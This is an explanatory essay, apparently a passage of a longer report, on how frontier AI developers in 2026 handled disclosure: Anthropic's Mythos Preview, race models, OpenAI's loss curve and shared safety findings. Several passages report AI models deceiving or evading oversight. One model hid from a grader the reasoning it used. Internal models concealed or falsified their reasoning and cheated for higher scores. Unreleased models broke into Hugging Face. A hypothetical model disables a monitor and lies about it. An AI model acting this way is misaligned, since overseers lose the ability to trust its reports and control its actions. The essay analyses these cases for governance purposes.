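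Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public but shared it through a programme to find and fix flaws in important software, which *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, got access, as did more than 40 other organisations. Google, a direct competitor of Anthropic, was also a launch partner. Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in usage credits and limited their use of the model to cybersecurity work.

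Anthropic disclosed a great deal about a model that most people could not use. The system card runs to more than 200 pages, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) separately assessed the risk from what the model might do on its own. The company judged this risk very low but higher than for its earlier models, and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It blacked out some passages to prevent misuse or protect trade secrets. Its technical staff could read these passages, and it planned to show them to some outside reviewers, who would also comment on whether the redactions were justified.

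Anthropic withheld the details of many unfixed flaws and published a cryptographic hash for each instead. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It reveals nothing about the contents, but once the document is public, anyone can check that it is the same one the company had when the hash was published. A company can use the same method to prove later what it knew on a given date.

Outsiders used the documents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* compared the reported incidents with its own list of warning signs. In one incident, the model reasoned internally about hiding its actions from a grader without writing that reasoning down.

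*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* compares Anthropic's dates with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary safety rules, and argues that the company probably broke them. The policy called for a public discussion of risk whenever Anthropic publicly deployed a significantly more capable model, and many partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before 7 April. Anthropic might answer that such limited access was not public deployment, which the policy did not define.

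A second rule gave the company 30 days to publish once it decided that an internal model posed significant extra risks. But the rule set no deadline for that decision, so a company could keep a dangerous internal model secret by putting the decision off. This loophole is more worrying than a delay of a few weeks. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first used it internally.

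Anthropic reported in an update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Fixing them was much slower. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had patched 75. Many of these maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data, objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, and denied that Anthropic's Mythos model was better than others at finding software flaws. But some of the evidence for Mythos's ability comes from organisations that could have contradicted Anthropic. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model.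 The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. The ability was probably real, but Schneier is right that outsiders could not check the totals.

On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. It expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It said that it did not yet have safeguards good enough for a general release and that, as far as it knew, no other developer did either. Within ten days it had released a successor in what Anthropic (2026) describes as two configurations of a single model: Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners. Outsiders had little way to tell whether the safeguards had improved that quickly or Anthropic had changed its standard.

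On 12 June the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable, and the company complied by shutting off both models for every customer (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and officials also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). The government soon let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the remaining controls less than three weeks after the order (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026).

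Kokotajlo had predicted that companies would hide their progress for fear of this sort of interference. Anthropic kept disclosing after the episode, but other developers might well conclude from it that they should say less.

### The debate over keeping models internal

In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had a stronger model, which it called only Model 2 and did not plan to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff already used it heavily for coding and other work. The company said it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but that the jump was smaller than the one Mythos Preview had made.

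*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some wanted to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

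They worried about whether the models could be controlled. Models that cheat for higher scores in training get better at it as they become more capable. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch the cheating, but sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it. Several employees also thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and staff feared executives would put profit first.

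OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and gave the example of delaying a recent model's pretraining to improve security.

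Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show how common these fears are at companies with thousands of employees, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But in the replies Mills quotes, the companies do not deny that the debate is happening, and Anthropic comes close to conceding the main objection to an internal-only policy.

Such a policy would stop customers from misusing a model and make it harder for rivals to distil it. It would do much less to prevent loss of control. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview in research, security and the training of other models, and the company acknowledged that this gave the model the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was worried about, including tampering with its successors' training data. Models can also harm outsiders before their release. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the break-in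 at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

An internal-only policy would also create much of the concentration of power that Kokotajlo feared. Mills describes one version, in which the companies keep their best models and give outsiders the benefits through products for business, science and mathematics. The companies would then choose which problems their best AI worked on, and everyone else would have to buy the results.

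### Announcing a model without releasing it

A company can take a middle course by announcing what a model can do but withholding the model, which at least lets people prepare. Mythos Preview gave some defenders about two months' head start before Anthropic released a model of its class to the public. But only about 200 organisations joined the programme, and Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would need such tools. Those outside the programme were warned but had to rely on weaker models.

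The announcement probably gave rivals little help. Less than three months later, OpenAI had a model that officials also wanted to limit to vetted partners. Companies usually need longer than that to plan and train a frontier model, so OpenAI was probably already close. This fits Kokotajlo's view that rivals race regardless, but it is a single case and is not evidence about open-weight developers.

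A company's restraint is weak evidence that its claims about a model are true. Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, but it released the successor only about two months later, planned to charge partners once their credits ran out, and benefited from what Schneier called "a fantastic PR move". Outside testers' results deserve more weight. Project Glasswing's terms barred partners from doing the alignment research that Kokotajlo wanted from outsiders, but Anthropic let other groups, including government bodies, test the model for loss of control.

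Whoever chooses who gets access also gains power. At first, Anthropic made that choice. Mowshowitz's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* later described the Commerce Department deciding who could use the world's most powerful model while it fought the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warned against responding to the danger with ever-tighter limits on access. Announcing a model doesn't take this power away from the people who hold it, but it lets others see that they have it and argue about how they use it, which isn't possible if the model is kept secret.

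Announcing a model is therefore better than silence in most cases, provided that some testers outside the company's control can examine it. The company should also not be free to choose when the announcement is due. Anthropic's 30-day rule allowed this, because the 30 days began only when the company judged its own model risky. Counting from the first day of internal use would prevent it, whether under the company's own rule or a law on reporting internal use.

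## Publishing how fast capability is advancing

Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview described one model. A developer can also publish a running measure of its progress, which lets outsiders see how fast its models are improving and guess when the next jump will come. Rivals can see it too, and they might relax if they learn they are far ahead or cut corners if they learn the race is close. Kokotajlo expects them to race about as hard as they can in either case. Researchers have modeled this problem mathematically since at least 2013, and in November 2026 OpenAI gave them a real case to study.

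### The curse of too much information

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*, the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

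A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger the maximum *µ*, the more capability matters compared with risk-taking, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when capabilities vary widely. The paper then looks for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own level of safety while the others keep theirs.

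Suppose two teams have *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If a team gives up one percentage point of safety, its chance of winning rises by half a percentage point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to go below full safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

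If each team knows its own capability but nothing about its rival's, its best choice is a safety level of half its capability. A weak team takes more risk because it has little hope of winning otherwise, while a strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on how far ahead it is. Suppose it leads by 0.3. If it chooses a safety level of 0.3, the other team can overtake it only by giving up safety altogether, which would guarantee a disaster. If the leader chooses a higher level, the other team can gain by choosing a lower one. The leader therefore chooses 0.3, which leaves a 70 per cent chance of disaster.

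| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows both |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.3 | 25% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 33% | 42% |

A leader who knows the gap is more careful when it is wide and far less careful when it is narrow. In this example, the harm outweighs the benefit on average. Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information" and state in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about one another and themselves.

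That is stronger than their own formulas support. Total ignorance is always at least as safe as the alternatives, but a developer deciding whether to publish cannot choose total ignorance. The paper notes that AI researchers in 2013 were close to that state because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A frontier developer today knows a good deal about its own models, so the relevant comparison is between the two columns of the table, and either can show the lower risk. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 1, the risk is 56 per cent when each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent when both know everything. A team that half welcomes its rival's success has less to gain from taking risks, so a leader who can see the gap can choose twice as much safety.

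The number of teams can affect the risk more than what the teams know. With five teams and the original settings, the risk is 60 per cent under total ignorance and about 67 per cent in the other two cases. Publishing makes almost no difference to the risk there, but a merger that removed a competitor would reduce it.

### When the leader can lose

In the 2013 model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption. Their competitors are two states building a dangerous military technology, but the set-up is otherwise much the same. If the two scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

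1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

The number *m*, the decisiveness of the race, sets how strongly a state's score affects its chance of winning. When *m* is 0, luck decides the winner. A state whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, 77 per cent if *m* is 6, and almost always if *m* is 30.

If luck mostly decides the race, a state gains almost nothing by cutting corners, so both states stay safe whatever they know. As decisiveness rises, private knowledge is at first more dangerous than public knowledge, because a state that knows it is weak takes risks against a rival whose capability it doesn't know. Public knowledge becomes more dangerous only when a small lead is enough to settle the race. In the paper's main example, where enmity is high, this happens when decisiveness reaches about *m* = 6.

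In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager pointed out that leading AI companies regularly published their capability results and still invested in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. They also warned readers against relying too much on any one model, including theirs.

Nobody can measure *m* directly, but Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people will think a race more decisive when they expect progress to be fast and predictable. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in the early years of the war, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government was spending heavily and in secret. If AI follows the same course, openness about progress is safest early on and becomes riskier as transformative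 AI approaches. Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2017 by a different argument. A developer with short timelines would then have more reason to worry about openness.

The paper's historical cases also show why disclosure has to be believable. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, hoping the United States would give up the contest. American intelligence could not check the claim, the Air Force estimated that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, also launched in 1957, was proof of Soviet capability that anyone could see, and it started a race between two countries that turned out to be only four months apart. These cases fit the theory, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence for it.

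Most of this work concerns what competitors should rationally do, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how people behaved. Players competed in pairs, and the main analysis covers 338 players. A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but each unsafe move raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Players were no more careful at 90 per cent than at 60, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Players' attitudes to risk also did not predict their choices.

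In the fullest analyses, a player's odds of choosing the unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, although that result was less robust. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone. All the players could see what their rivals were doing, so the experiment cannot show how they would have behaved without that information.

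Rivals may respond differently to news of a developer's progress than to news of its precautions. A developer that publishes only its progress tells others that they are falling behind. If it also gives them good evidence that it is taking precautions, some may take precautions too. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for firms in a dangerous race. When the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each firm would like to stop if and only if its rivals do. If a firm cannot see clearly whether a rival has stopped, the contest becomes a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other to give up first.

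### OpenAI's loss curve

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text, and that the techniques applied afterwards mostly harness it. On that view, the rate at which models' predictions improve shows how fast AI is advancing.

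A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on each token in a text is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that token. If a model gives three successive tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, its losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.69, which average 0.92. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here about 2.5. This means the average loss is about the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over two and a half tokens each time.

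OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Aubard (2026), in *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes*, gives the approximate losses from Pachocki's essay as 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the unnamed model. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76.

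Two days later, the evaluation nonprofit METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted a line with one bend to the losses of the published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. A government would want to know about this acceleration and could not have worked it out from OpenAI's products.

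The acceleration in 2026 may be partly a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reported that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected one and that OpenAI admits its test set is small. Others wondered whether OpenAI had corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, but that change came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it cannot by itself explain the acceleration. Mowshowitz doubted that the acceleration was an artefact.

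Pachocki acknowledged that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Competitors could now see, as Mowshowitz noted, that OpenAI's pretraining had barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began improving quickly with GPT-5.3. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the "rare transparency" and concluded that pretraining was still improving. A rival that had been moving its money out of pretraining now had a reason to move it back. The published curve does not show how OpenAI got its results, so the rival would still have to find the methods.

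A company can also gain by revealing its progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists reasons that earlier research had given for firms to do this in patent races, including signaling strength and persuading cautious competitors to drop out. Publishing a steep curve could do both for OpenAI. I see no way for outsiders to distinguish that motive from the one Pachocki gave, but the information is useful to them either way.

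Several people who often criticise AI companies were pleased. Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said it had shared more than Anthropic had. Cotra hoped that other companies would do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, was less impressed and observed that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

### The limits Pachocki proposed

Yudkowsky's remark is relevant to the second half of the essay, where Pachocki proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. The industry would then set another limit.

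*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and says developers may not be testing for them. He also expects models in that range to be harder to audit and better at noticing when they are being tested. His case for a limit is therefore that if nobody can predict what a model with a loss of 0.69 will be able to do, and the usual ways of checking it are getting worse, it makes sense to stop and improve the checks first. But the same uncertainty means that no one can show 0.70 to be the right place to stop, since a dangerous capability could appear at 0.74 or at 0.60.

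### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded within two weeks. On 4 December, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution and loss an excellent research tool, but he thought loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

Nobody can compare the two companies' loss figures, because each company measures loss on its own private code and some code is easier to predict than other code. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

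The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 99 on a passage of code. If one company splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.99 and 0.76. That difference comes entirely from how the companies split the text, and it is as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the unnamed model in OpenAI's essay. A limit on raw loss per token would therefore restrict Anthropic long before it restricted OpenAI.

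A fairly simple technical solution to this problem is for everyone to test on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think that a reasonable third party could make a shared test set without much difficulty. The third party would have to keep the test set secret, since a model trained on it would score far too well.

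Kaplan's other objections are harder to answer. Pretraining is only the first stage of training. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards a model for outputs that score well, and this can make it much more capable without changing the loss of the pretrained model underneath. Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) tabulates:

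| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 clearly has the best loss of the four models but ranks third in capability. Loss also doesn't track capability across Anthropic's own Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

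A public measure shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index of many benchmarks began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in that period, so anyone tracking only loss would have missed the 2024 acceleration, though they would have caught the one in 2026.

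Kaplan expects that if companies agree to stop improving pretraining, they will put the effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". Karnofsky's worry about how Magma trains its models would then apply, because heavier use of rewards gives a model more opportunities to learn to deceive its trainers. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the time looking for better training methods.

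Kaplan would rather combine several measures, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These describe what people are worried about better than loss does, but they are harder to measure precisely, and a company has more room to argue about whether it has reached a limit on them. Anthropic said it would share data with OpenAI and others.

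### How much a limit on loss would slow

Pachocki had already conceded that scores are hard to compare across companies and that loss doesn't reflect later training. Larsen and colleagues, of Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, added that a company could cheat by making a capable model score badly. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to every token that contains one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once, but subtler versions may exist, and some honest changes to training would also change the score.

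They were more worried about progress that piles up unused. Under a limit, researchers would keep discovering better ways to train models, but their companies would not be allowed to use them at full scale. A thief could take the discoveries to a developer outside the agreement. The limit might also lapse. If it held for twelve months and companies then caught up with the old trend in three, fifteen months' worth of progress would arrive in three months. Larsen and colleagues reply that this is worse than no limit only if the later rush does more harm than the extra year does good, and that some limits might last or end gradually. They support the proposal as a first step and would like it to cover research on training methods too.

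*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. It compares open-weight models whose pretrained versions had the same perplexity. Their capability scores still rose about half as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds at the frontier, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, and companies under a limit would try harder to improve everything else. Halving the speed would still help a developer that needs time for safety work a lot. In the earlier example, a rival four months behind would become a rival eight months behind, so there would again be enough time for the five months of testing, provided that the developer had already finished its own model when the slowdown began.

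Neither company's essay, in the parts of the debate described here, addresses how the race models apply to this proposal. If the two companies publish curves on scales that can't be compared, readers can see how fast each company is improving but not which is ahead. In the 2013 model, the danger comes from developers learning that the gap between them is small. So far OpenAI and Anthropic have exchanged loss figures without revealing the gap, although public benchmarks give each a fair idea of how the other's released models compare with its own.

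A common limit would need comparable scores, and publishing those would reveal the gap between the companies. This might not matter much if they trusted one another to stop at the limit, because neither could win by passing it first. Without that trust, each would know exactly how close the other was to the limit and have no assurance that it would stop there. An outside assessor could avoid some of this problem by collecting the scores privately and announcing only whether each developer was below the limit, which would give rivals much less to race against than published scores would.

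## Sharing safety findings with rival developers

Sharing a safety finding may help rivals avoid a disaster, whereas sharing a loss curve shows them how fast a developer is moving. An AI catastrophe at one company would hurt everyone, so a developer usually gains when its rivals make their models safer, even if it gets nothing in return. It gains less, and may lose, if the finding also helps them catch up. Karnofsky's principle of selective information sharing covers such cases, but a company needs a procedure to apply it.

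### From a finding to a decision

The company can start by listing everything that a finding would reveal. For instance, a report on a fault in a new model tells readers that the model exists, roughly what it can do and perhaps how the company trained it. The company then estimates how much the finding would help each possible recipient make its models safer, and how much it would help that recipient catch up. After that, it chooses the audience, and then what form the disclosure will take and how long to delay it. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that there are options between full disclosure and complete secrecy. A company can, for example, tell a few outside researchers before it tells the public.

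The risk of sharing depends on how much of its lead the company can spare. Suppose a technique would lower the risk that a rival's AI causes a catastrophe from 10 per cent to 8. If sharing it would leave the company a month less for testing, and that would raise the risk from its own AI by three percentage points, the company should keep the technique to itself. It should share the technique if it can lose a month of its lead without cutting its testing.

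This creates a problem for Karnofsky's advice to decide case by case. The developer in the earlier example has three months of its lead to spare. If it shares four findings that each bring its rival a month closer, each decision may look harmless by itself, but the fourth takes a month away from testing. The developer therefore needs to keep a running total of how much lead time it has lost through disclosures.

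Suppose a developer finds a flaw in a common method of training models to write code. The method rewards a model whenever its program passes automatic tests, but it also trains the model to behave better when there are signs that it is being monitored. Rivals already use the method, so a warning would do little to help them catch up. The developer should warn all of them, including the careless ones, which are the least likely to find the flaw themselves. It should send a description of the flaw, a way to test for it and a fix if it has one. It can publish the finding soon afterwards, unless outsiders could exploit the flaw in models already on sale.

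Wasil and colleagues observe that a company can disclose later but can't take a disclosure back, which favours waiting when in doubt. But waiting to disclose this flaw is also hard to reverse, because a rival that starts a training run next week may spend months building the flaw into its next model.

Sharing a safety technique calls for more care when the technique also makes models more useful. Suppose a developer finds a way to break a model's long answers into small claims that people can check. This helps people catch mistakes and deception, but the developer can also use the checks to train the model to do longer tasks. It might share the technique only with companies that would use it for safety and keep it secret, or it might check their models itself without handing over the training method. Once it sells a product that depends on the technique, rivals will start working out how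 the technique works, and there will be less reason to keep it secret.

Suppose an unreleased model switches off a monitoring program and then tells researchers that the program crashed. The full records would reveal a lot about the model. If the researchers can reproduce the deception in an older, public model, they can tell rivals how to do the same and say very little about the new one. If they can't, the most important part of the warning is that only the more capable model deceives people, and rivals need to know roughly how capable it is. The developer could send them a description of the circumstances and a test they can run, while an outside assessor checks the full records. It should do this quickly, because a rival may be training a similar model. Telling the authorities is a separate decision, and the law may already require it.

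### Who counts as cautious

Karnofsky left open how to tell cautious developers from incautious ones. A developer needs to judge its rivals only when a finding is dual-use, because a warning about a common flaw can go to everyone. It then has to judge their security as well as their intentions, since a company that takes misalignment very seriously may still be easy to steal from.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that each company set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from its safety and security teams, and use a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before it publishes research or shares a model. The board could judge a finding well, but it would know much less about other companies, and its own company gains from thinking its rivals careless. It would help if rivals showed their caution through sacrifices, such as delaying a release, but this evidence goes out of date, and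 a rival that changes its policies still keeps everything it has learned.

Membership of an industry body is a more convenient test. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) points out that neither SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, nor any startup is a member. A careful startup would therefore fail the test.

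A neutral body could make the judgement instead, as the IAIA does in Karnofsky's scenario. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reported in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it would set standards for testing models and certify outside auditors. It is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. An authority like this could replace each company's private opinion of its rivals with a published standard, but its founders would be three of the companies with the most to gain from a standard that smaller competitors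 cannot meet.

### The lesson of human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is roughly how Magma trains its models, shows how hard these judgements are. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and chose the one closer to what they wanted. The researchers trained a model to predict these choices, then trained the robot to behave in ways the model rated highly. About 900 choices, less than an hour's work for one person, were enough to teach the robot to do a backflip. The researchers hoped to give AI goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down.

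RLHF turned out to be commercially valuable. In early 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, followed that November and set off a wave of investment in AI.

Critics say RLHF made chatbots pleasant enough to sell without making them trustworthy, and conclude that safety researchers helped to start the race they feared. Christiano defended the work in a January 2023 essay. He thought companies could have got much of the commercial benefit from simpler methods, such as training models to imitate good answers, and that RLHF was a necessary step towards better ways of supervising AI. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have hidden what models could do for a while and made later progress more abrupt.

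The size of RLHF's effect remains a matter of judgement, because nobody can observe the past few years without it. But following the procedure described above would probably have led to publication in 2017, when the technique had mainly been shown to work on simulated robots and video games. An estimate of how much publishing a technique would help rivals should therefore cover the models it might train in five years' time. Sharing RLHF only with careful developers would not have helped much either, because OpenAI and DeepMind, which had invented it, would have ranked among the most careful in 2017.

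### What developers have shared

Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement in March 2025 to share three kinds of information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists these as weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal models; and worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or the ability to act autonomously. A company that receives information may use it only for nine purposes, including testing models, improving safeguards and safety research.

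The hypothetical flaw in a training method would probably count as a weakness, and the deceptive model might count as a worrying capability. The dual-use technique fits less well, because the three categories describe dangers rather than remedies. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, members have nevertheless exchanged "enhanced safety protocols", security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). They have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for questions about biology and hacking whose answers could be used for good or harm.

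The Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements at its member companies, but neither document describes a specific improvement or reports how often members share information. *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, a comment on an online forum, notes that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how anyone would enforce it. The evidence shows that rivals can build a working channel, but it does not show that they use it to share alarming findings.

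In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results. Each used its own tests and switched off some of the external safeguards on the models it supplied. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini in simulated situations where they could flatter users, help with crimes, protect themselves from shutdown or undermine oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as its own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, such as planning terrorist attacks. Every model except o3 showed some tendency to flatter users.

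OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at putting the developer's instructions ahead of a user's, but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On questions designed to make models invent facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's models refused far less often but made more mistakes.

Each company published unflattering results about itself, and a rival's tests can find faults that a company's own tests miss. But the exercise covered only publicly available models, a limit that the International Center for Law & Economics mentions when discussing how legal uncertainty may hold back deeper cooperation. Neither company had to do the hardest part of sharing, which is letting a rival examine a model whose existence is still secret. That same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude over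 an alleged breach of its terms but said it would still allow access for safety testing, which suggests that safety cooperation can survive a commercial dispute, at least when the models are already public.

Joint papers are an easier way for rival developers to share safety findings. In July 2025 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urged developers to preserve their ability to monitor models' written reasoning. Such papers suit arguments and methods that everyone should have, because the researchers do not have to decide who receives them.

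In September 2026, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, revealed that the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Soon afterwards, OpenAI and Anthropic published loss curves, from which each company learned more about the other's unreleased work than it had from the 2025 tests.

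### Competition law

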